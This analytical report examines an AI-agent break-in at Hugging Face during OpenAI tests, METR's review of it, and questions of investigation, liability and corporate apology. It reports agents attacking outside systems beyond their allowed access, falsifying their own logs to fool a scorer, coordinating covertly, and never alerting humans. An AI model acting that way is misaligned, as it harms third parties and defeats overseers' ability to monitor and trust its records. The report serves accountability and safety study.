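Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August for an outside review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had asked for the review and limited the dates it covered.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the review. OpenAI paid no fee but gave the researchers free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the review's scope and terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the report notes any other removal that mattered to the conclusions.

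The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records came from 7 July or later. METR saw only one agent's transcript from before 6 July.

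The original plan was for a two-day visit, during which OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to continue with what it had already provided because collecting the rest would take too long. After a second visit, METR reported that most of the relevant activity seemed to be missing. OpenAI checked and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board.

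METR learned only on that third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own logs. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the review twice, but an important finding should not depend on whether the company under investigation invites the investigators back.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. That connection would disqualify a human investigator. METR found that the model made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its write-ups did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied.

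### What the agents were doing

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas on a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually used the board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of another agent with the same task and began assigning jobs. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest.

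METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Both were using a system that the agents had broken into.

METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents reasoned that alerting someone was not their job or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI can fix the second problem by giving every agent under test a simple way to reach a person, though it is less certain that agents would use it.

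### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and went to Hugging Face for that purpose. METR disagrees. It says that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task in the test, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

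As far as METR can tell, the scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. If so, hundreds of agents broke into a company to get round a check that did not exist.

METR's evidence for the motive comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI model sorted their stated reasons, and an agent could have several. METR had no time to check this sorting carefully. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures make OpenAI's account seem more incomplete than false, but METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers carried on.

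What the agents were trying to do affects what OpenAI needs to repair. If they were trying to get the answers, the company could hide the answers better. If they were trying to fool whatever was checking them, they might also falsify their logs, which investigators rely on. METR found false records of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases it saw were small tests.

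OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for altering transcripts was always to fool the scorer, never to fool people. This weakens the argument that they set out to deceive OpenAI's staff, which matters under California's reporting law.

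### What the review left out

METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

The review therefore covers the order of events and part of the cause, but not what the staff knew or whether the safeguards were adequate. A negligence claim would depend on those two questions, so a company that expected to be sued would want the same limits. There is no evidence that OpenAI set them for that reason, and they could have an innocent explanation, since METR's expertise is in how models behave.

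One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. That is a little harsh, given how much OpenAI eventually handed over and how badly some of the findings reflect on its models. METR describes a subtler problem. It writes that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-accident investigators do not face this pressure, because they do not depend on an airline's invitation.

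### How aviation investigates accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives.

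In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. It is independent of the aviation regulator, whose own rules or inspections may have contributed to a crash. It can enter premises, demand records and compel testimony, but it cannot punish anyone. It recommends changes, which regulators and companies may reject.

With roughly 400 employees, the NTSB cannot know every aircraft in detail. It therefore invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join an investigation as "parties" and lend technical experts to help gather the facts. These experts cannot be lawyers or represent insurers, and the NTSB's staff write the analysis without them. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about it, though Tesla said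 it had withdrawn. Critics of the party system worry that a manufacturer's experts can still steer investigators away from its mistakes.

A federal statute bars any part of the board's report on an accident from being used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the board can say plainly what went wrong without deciding who pays. Victims can generally still use the factual reports of individual investigators, but they have to hire their own experts to argue about what those facts mean.

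A safety investigation can produce a fuller account than a prosecution. Only the safety driver faced charges over the Uber crash in Arizona, but the NTSB also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of drivers, and the state's lack of oversight.

Aviation also has a principle called "just culture", under which an airline or regulator should not punish people for honest mistakes that are understandable given their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The principle would probably protect OpenAI's on-call staff for their advice of 27 June, but not anyone who approved the July restart expecting the agents to get out again. Just culture applies to individuals, so it would not excuse OpenAI as a company in either case.

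### What would carry over to AI

| | METR and Redwood Research, 2026 | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Agreed with OpenAI | The NTSB |
| Records | What OpenAI chose to supply | Can demand them |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Can compel testimony |
| Testing | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model | Can examine and test the wreckage |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB decides, with legal limits on trade secrets |

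The party system would suit AI well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its research network, so its engineers would have to help investigate. JFrog, Modal and Hugging Face could lend experts too, but an independent body would write the analysis.

Record-keeping would need more work. Large airliners must carry recorders that can survive a crash, but American law sets no comparable standard for an AI developer's test records. The July transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. System resets had erased some passages, and the agents had falsified others. The equivalent of a flight recorder would be a complete, timestamped copy of the transcripts that the agents could not access.

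AI incidents are in one respect easier to investigate than crashes, because an investigator can run the model again under similar conditions. But OpenAI had encrypted the research model and locked it away. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not test the model responsible for most of the attack. An investigator could run such a model in a sealed environment with the developer's help.

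Secrecy is less of an obstacle when investigators can see material that they don't publish. OpenAI withheld some details about training and computing budgets to protect its intellectual property. Aircraft makers also have trade secrets, which the NTSB can see but may publish only in limited circumstances. It can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording, but not the audio. Under the same approach, investigators could read all of an agent's reasoning even if the public saw only extracts.

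No American agency has a legal duty to investigate AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. Legislators would have to create one, decide which incidents it must investigate and find enough people who understand the models but do not depend on the companies that make them. Aviation's rule for which country leads an investigation would also be awkward to apply, since an agent may run in one country, pass through a second and cause harm in a third.

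The findings might also be less certain than those of an air crash investigation. A metallurgist can often say why a wing broke, but even with full access, researchers may not be able to say why a model's training led it to attack a stranger.

### Learning and litigation

A company that expects to be sued has reason to investigate thoroughly, but also to keep what it learns to itself. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It usually also protects material that lawyers or their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. For this reason, the lawyers, rather than the security department, commonly hire the forensic firm after a break-in.

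OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", so CrowdStrike's private explanation of the facts might remain secret. A claimant can still seek the facts themselves by asking for server logs and questioning staff under oath.

This protection can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without litigation. OpenAI also says that it engaged CrowdStrike to validate findings and help improve its technology and procedures. A claimant would surely point to these ordinary business purposes.

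Secrecy can also make the investigation worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a report at all. Engineers then have less information to help them prevent the next attack.

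Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a safety measure that a company took after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Without this rule, a company might delay repairs for fear that they would be taken as an admission of fault. Hugging Face, for example, could not use OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for severe alerts to prove that the response in June was careless. But if OpenAI denied that such a limit was feasible, Hugging Face could use the new limit to show that it was.

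Rule 407 covers the repair but not always the investigation behind it. Many courts admit tests and reports that a company produced after an accident. OpenAI tested its safeguards and published its finding that its ordinary product protections sharply reduced such attacks. A future claimant might be able to use that finding as evidence against OpenAI, even if OpenAI's later decision to use the protections could not be used that way.

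A bar like the NTSB's on using its reports in damages suits would reduce this problem for an independent investigator's conclusions. Extending the bar to everything a company publishes about itself would be a mistake, because the company could then prevent the people it had harmed from using its most damaging facts in court.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Investigators also need staff to speak to them freely. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

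Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

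OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the company's investigation found a breach "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the first reports did not say what information was involved or who received it, and did not connect the dismissals with the METR review. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also found that the company gave no more specific reasons.

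The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers have an interest in being seen as whistleblowers, and OpenAI has an interest in treating the matter as one of confidentiality. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to investigators could break a rule while doing it. Either way, the next investigation could suffer, because staff who don't know which conversation led to their colleagues losing their jobs will be wary of talking to investigators at all.

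California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling serious incidents when they report grave dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but it does not mention outside researchers such as METR. Before an investigation starts, a company could at least put in writing what its staff may share and promise not to punish them for sharing it.

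### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

METR had examined many other cases before the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or faking results. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the cases came from published documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests. The count cannot show how common such behaviour is, because a company that told METR more would appear more often.

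In late July, just before its review began, METR called on developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted:

- running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour
- reading complete transcripts
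- interviewing staff
- searching the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour

METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through narrower investigations. For its August review, which was one of these narrower investigations, METR had the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts, but could not run the main model or trace the behaviour to its training.

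Illinois's SB 315 instead requires outside audits, which are a useful addition to incident investigations but a poor substitute for them. An auditor typically compares what a company does with a written standard, which may be the company's own safety plan. In the spring of 2026, a good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning barely covered research tests, but the audit would not have explained why agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can also pass an audit by following a weak plan.

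An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company before anything goes wrong. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would let outside evaluators such as METR check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board when an internal team first saw it and asked why nobody had told the security staff, which would have been more useful than even the best report in August.

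On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. The dismissed researchers feared that it would pull back from METR, which OpenAI denies. The assessors' independence will depend largely on whether the contracts let them choose their own questions, examine incidents without being invited and publish criticism that the company dislikes. Even a generous contract would last only as long as OpenAI wanted it to, whereas the NTSB can compel companies to hand over records.

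## Public explanation, apology and repair

OpenAI published two long statements about the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July and 26 August 2026, and neither contains the word "sorry". But on 29 September it apologised to Australia for less serious intrusions into government websites. Decades of research on apologies in business, medicine and law help explain this difference and help us judge how much it matters.

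### Three kinds of crisis

The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs argues that what a company should say after something goes wrong depends mostly on how much people hold it responsible. His 2007 situational crisis communication theory divides crises into three groups.

| Type of crisis | Examples | How much people blame the company | Advised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, sabotage, false rumour | Hardly at all | Give the facts; point out that the company is a victim too |
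| Accidental | Equipment failure, technical fault in a product | A little | Explain that nobody intended the harm or could fully control events |
| Preventable | Human error, lawbreaking, knowingly putting people at risk | A lot | Apologise and compensate |

In every case, Coombs wants the company to begin by telling the people at risk how to protect themselves, showing concern for them and explaining what it is doing to prevent a repeat.

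People hold a company more responsible for a crisis if it has had a similar one before. Coombs therefore advises a company with such a history, or with a bad reputation, to respond as if the crisis were one step more serious. After a second accident, for example, it should apologise and offer compensation.

Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan pooled the research on Coombs's theory in 2016. They found that a company's reputation depended much more on how much people held it responsible than on whether it had followed the theory's advice. Careful wording probably helps a company only a little if people already blame it.

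Coombs's theory is also about protecting a reputation, which is different from treating victims properly. A company that hid its mistakes would appear to have had an accident, and could follow the theory's advice fully without apologising to the people it harmed.

### Why autonomous harm is hard to place

Harm caused by an AI system acting on its own partly fits each of Coombs's groups. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own network, through an unknown flaw in a supplier's software, which makes OpenAI look partly like a victim. Nobody wanted the attack, so it resembles an accident. But the attack also looks preventable, because staff had run the agents without protections that OpenAI already used in its products. Coombs separates technical errors from human ones, and an agent's attack usually involves both, because the model produces the behaviour and people make it possible.

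How the public judges such a case depends on what it knows. On 21 July OpenAI described a "highly isolated" test environment, a previously unknown flaw and models that went to extreme lengths. Someone who knew only this would probably have called the break-in an accident. After the technical report came out in August, Axios led its coverage with the warnings OpenAI had missed.

In late September the New York Times reported that, months before the break-in, two employees had written to top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the newspaper's summary. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters had seen messages in which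 they raised their concerns. If the account is accurate, managers accepted a risk that their own staff had pointed out, so the break-in belongs in the preventable group.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that favours growth over safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Sam Altman rejected the state's account at a New York Times conference in November, although Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) also quotes him in Spanish as calling the incident "un completo error" (a complete mistake). He argued that developers can make AI safe only by exposing it to real use, because some risks don't appear until then. That is a reasonable defence of releasing products gradually, but it has little to do with a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and was trying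 to keep off the internet.

The Australian intrusions happened in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the public learned of them afterwards, so they looked like a repeat. On Coombs's theory, the appearance of a repeat would have been enough to call for an apology, even if each intrusion was an accident. In July, OpenAI repeatedly described the break-in as "unprecedented", which implied that there was no history of similar incidents. OpenAI's change of tone between July and September fits the theory well, though a government that can regulate a company also has more power to extract an apology than a firm with about 200 employees does.

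### What OpenAI said in July

William Benoit, another communication researcher, describes five ways people and companies try to repair their image after an accusation. They can deny it, evade responsibility (by calling the act an accident, for instance), make the act seem less offensive, promise to put things right, or admit fault and ask for forgiveness, which he calls mortification. One statement can combine several of these.

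In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI mostly tries to make the act seem less offensive and promises to put things right. The title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", presents the victim as a partner and leaves out who attacked it. OpenAI thanks Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration", promises stricter controls and encourages other companies to apply for special access to its models for their own defence. Altman wrote on X that day that OpenAI had suffered "a significant security incident" and thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Confirms 'Significant Security Incident' as Model Hacked Hugging Face*.

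The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is fair about the tone, but the statement also contained facts that hurt OpenAI, including that the company had deliberately left its safeguards off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, supplied a friendly quotation for the statement, thanking OpenAI and arguing that AI safety needs openness. His company's business is built on openness, so he had his own reasons for sounding friendly.

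Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the break-in because the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). It is sensible not to guess at causes, but the company could still have disclosed the agents' takeover of an internal service, which its security staff had by then known about for more than two weeks.

In *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that OpenAI's statement of 25 September called attacks "interactions". Some of the agents' contacts with other websites were harmless, so OpenAI needed a neutral word for the whole set. It had less reason to use one for the cases where agents got past security controls.

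### The parts of a full apology

Writers on apology divide it up in slightly different ways, but a full one has at least five parts:

- naming the wrong
- accepting responsibility for it
- expressing regret
- offering repair
- committing to change

Sympathy alone expresses only regret, often weakly. A bystander could say "We are sorry that your servers were disrupted." The statement becomes an apology when the speaker also says whose fault the disruption was.

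Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount tested which parts of an apology people care about most. In two studies published in 2016, 755 participants judged apologies for an accountant's incorrect tax return. Accepting responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair. Asking for forgiveness mattered least.

However, accepting responsibility does not always change how onlookers react. Coombs and Sherry Holladay found in 2008 that people who read about an accident responded about equally well to sympathy, compensation and an apology. None of the participants was a victim, and the company seemed to bear little responsibility for the accident. A company could reasonably conclude that sympathy is enough after a true accident, but the study gives it little reason to think so once people have learned that it ignored warnings.

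### Who can apologise for an agent

An apology has to come from someone who can compensate the people harmed and make sure the next test is safer. An AI agent can do neither, though it can probably write a very good apology. When the harm happens in an internal test, the company that ran the agent has to apologize.

The company still has to decide what it is apologising for. Suppose a builder leaves a crane unsecured when he knows a storm is coming, and it falls on a neighbour's greenhouse. He could politely say "We're sorry the crane fell on your greenhouse", but he would explain and acknowledge what went wrong if he said "We're sorry that we left it unsecured when we knew a storm was coming". If he had secured the crane properly and it fell anyway, he could honestly apologise only for the damage and offer to pay for it.

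When an AI system does something that no person chose, the company can regret the act, answer for it and repair the damage, but it can apologise in the full sense only for decisions its people made. At OpenAI, those decisions include running the test without its usual protections, failing to pass on what a team saw in May and restarting the test on 7 July. An apology that covers only what "our models" did leaves them all out.

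OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October for the agents' access to the websites and for OpenAI's slow response to it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He did not apologise for the decisions that had let the agents reach the websites. The newspaper also reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". An unsophisticated intrusion should have been easier to prevent, which rather weakens his description of the breaches as accidental.

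Kwon's best-known words, "not good enough", were about how OpenAI notified the Australian government. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that a committee member asked why OpenAI had emailed a generic inbox instead of contacting ministers directly. Kwon replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, "but it's not good enough". This is a good apology for a late and badly addressed email, but anyone who sees only the headline could take it for an admission about the intrusion itself.

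In its written apology of 29 September, OpenAI said that its models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to", as quoted in News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). A week later, Kwon's opening statement said "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. Kwon's wording leaves out the admission that the agents had no right to be there and only denies that anyone at OpenAI sent them. The change may only mean that a different person drafted the statement, but hacking laws usually require a lack of authorisation, so a lawyer would prefer the later wording.

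An apology is also usually more convincing when it comes from the person with the most authority, because it is harder for the company to go back on. The Straits Times reports that Altman declined to appear at the hearing, and that Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the hearing seriously but was much less well known than Altman.

### Comparing the companies' statements

| Statement | Names the wrong | Accepts responsibility | Expresses regret | Offers repair | Commits to change |
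|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July, with later updates | Yes, a break-in at Hugging Face by its models | In part: says that it left safeguards off, but admits no fault | No | Forensic help and special access to its models | Yes, stricter controls |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Yes, in detail | Mostly: admits a weak response to early warnings | In part: "this incident should never have occurred" | Nothing new | Yes, with specific rules on monitoring and stopping tests |
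| OpenAI (Kwon), 6 October | Yes, access to Australian government websites | For the slow response, but not for the decisions before the access | Yes: "We are sorry" | A task force in Australia | Yes, immediate notice and monitoring in real time |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Yes, access to three organisations' systems | In part: blames failures in the test environment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; promised outside evaluators in September |
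| Meta, August | Yes, a break-in at an outside organisation | Blames a misconfiguration by the evaluator, Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, September | Confirmed a case after a press report | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for Anthropic, Meta and Google come from press reports of their disclosures, so "unclear" does not mean the company failed to do something. Meta's explanation is what Benoit calls shifting the blame. The evaluator may have made the immediate mistake, but Meta chose the evaluator and supplied the model, so it could still apologise for its own part.

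Australia received nearly all the elements of a full apology. A News reports that OpenAI had also promised technical support to the affected agencies in September. Hugging Face received a much more detailed explanation of what went wrong, but OpenAI does not apologise to it in any of the statements in the table.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had been deeply disappointed by the delay in telling his government. After the written apology, he called OpenAI "very constructive and open", as paraphrased in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). His government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, so he had reasons besides the apology to speak well of the company.

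### Whether apologies settle disputes

The best-known experiments are by Jennifer Robbennolt, an American law professor and psychologist. In one, published in 2003, she asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had hit and injured them while they were walking. All considered the same settlement offer, but the cyclist's words varied.

| What the cyclist offered | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
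|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full apology, accepting responsibility | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

With only about 50 people in each group, the gap between sympathy and silence could be due to chance, but the gap between sympathy and a full apology is too large to dismiss as chance. A second experiment suggested that sympathy alone does the most harm when the injury is serious or the other person is clearly at fault. If the same is true of companies, a sympathetic but evasive statement becomes riskier as evidence of fault comes out.

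But companies usually negotiate through lawyers, who react differently to apologies. When Robbennolt later gave similar cases to practising lawyers, an apology tended to raise the amount they hoped to win, because they saw it as useful evidence. An apology that would soften an injured pedestrian might therefore have less effect on a company's lawyers.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, investigating them, apologising and offering compensation if the care had been unreasonable. If they found the care reasonable, they explained why and defended themselves in court if necessary. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the hospitals' records from 1995 to 2007, before and after the full programme began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell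 from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the monthly cost of liability fell by more than half.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may account for only part of the decline. It also paid people, which goes well beyond teaching doctors to apologise.

Laws that only make apologies legally safer have done less well. More than 30 American states prevent patients from using some kinds of medical apology as evidence. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied these laws in 2019, using records from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference. The other doctors became more likely to be sued, and their insurers paid more per claim. However, earlier research by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found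 that such laws could speed up settlements.

McMichael and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A patient can learn from an apology that someone made a mistake, and then look for other evidence. Surgical patients more often know already that something has gone wrong. Like the patients who don't know, many victims of an AI agent may have no idea that anyone has been in their systems, or whose agent it was, until the developer tells them. A developer that tells them can therefore create a claim against itself that would otherwise never have existed, and a company that thinks only about lawsuits will see this as a reason to stay quiet.

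### Telling people before someone else does

Companies have a reputational reason to disclose a crisis before others do. Lawyers have long told juries about their own client's weaknesses before the other side can, which psychologists call stealing thunder. When Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested this for companies in 2005, participants found a company more credible if it revealed a crisis itself than if they heard about it from someone else. Those who found the company credible also saw the crisis as less severe. In 2012, An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe found that a company that disclosed a crisis first could protect its reputation by just giving information, while one that responded after someone else had disclosed it did better if it apologised.

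OpenAI named its own models as Hugging Face's attackers before any journalist did. But when its agents used a German wiki as a message board, OpenAI acknowledged it only after Reuters had reported it. The company then said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Its silence had become part of the story, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, stresses that it had lasted for weeks.

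In October, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026). Such a warning prepares people for bad news and helps them judge how seriously to take it, but it will work only as long as nobody finds a worse case.

It is hard for a company to both speak early and apologise fully, because it rarely knows on the first day what it should apologise for. The Michigan hospitals dealt with this by telling the patient at once and apologising for a mistake only after finding that they had made one. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC, he said that the week before, the company had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

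### Whether people blame the machine

Companies may also suffer less if people think a machine was at fault. In eight experiments published in 2021, Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found that participants judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm's error had caused the harm than when a person's had, apparently because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so less responsibility. This leniency shrank when the algorithm seemed human or could learn. Today's agents seem human and can learn, so the companies that run them may not get the leniency found in older studies of simple software.

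Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of discrimination, most of them about hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a manager did, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. They were also less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced.

In the three studies in Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), participants who saw a mind in an AI system blamed the system more. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. A company might therefore gain by describing its agents as wilful, which is one reason people dispute words such as "rogue".

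All three sets of experiments used short descriptions of invented or simplified cases. None involved hundreds of agents breaking into a company, or weeks of news about what the developer had known. People may stop being lenient towards machines once they learn who switched off the safeguards.

### When an apology becomes evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that one side offers as proof. But a claimant can use the defendant's own statements against it. If a chief strategy officer says his company was at fault, the company it harmed can present those words to a jury. An apology does not decide a case by itself. In 1982 Vermont's supreme court held that a doctor's apology and her admission that she had made a mistake did not establish that her care was negligent.

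California protects some apologies. Under section 1160 of its Evidence Code, a claimant in a civil case cannot use expressions of sympathy to prove liability if they relate to the "pain, suffering, or death of a person involved in an accident". The protection has several limits that matter for AI companies:

- An accident must involve injury or death, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.
- A company can be a legal person, but it cannot feel pain or suffer.
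- The speaker must address the victim or the victim's family, and OpenAI published its statements to the world.
- A statement of fault remains usable, even in the same sentence as the sympathy.

Section 1160 therefore probably does not cover an apology for a corporate computer intrusion. Even if it did, it would protect only the part of the apology that Robbennolt's participants found unconvincing.

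OpenAI might have avoided the word "sorry" for this reason, but by 26 August this gave it little protection. Saying "sorry" expresses regret, but admitting fault is what hurts a defendant, and OpenAI had already published something close to an admission. In its statement that day, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, has "could have" instead, which admits only that a better response was possible. Both documents add that this is clear in hindsight, which helps a defendant because courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time.

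The law in New South Wales, where Kwon apologised, protects apologies far more than California's does. The state's Civil Liability Act covers apologies for almost any kind of civil wrong, and stops claimants from using them as evidence of fault even when the speaker admits fault. Testimony to an Australian parliamentary committee also has its own strong protection in Australian courts. A company could therefore apologise properly at much less legal risk in Sydney than in San Francisco, though there is no evidence that OpenAI chose its words with this in mind.

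California's legislators could encourage better apologies after AI incidents by extending section 1160 to corporate victims and to admissions of fault. McMichael's findings suggest that they should not expect fewer lawsuits. Victims should still have the right to use the facts that a company discloses with its apology.

### Hugging Face's request for $100 million

Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and then posted two requests to the company on X on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the complete records of what its agents had done, so that outsiders could study them, and to commit computing power worth $100 million to building better defences. Several news reports describe the second request as a demand for $100 million.

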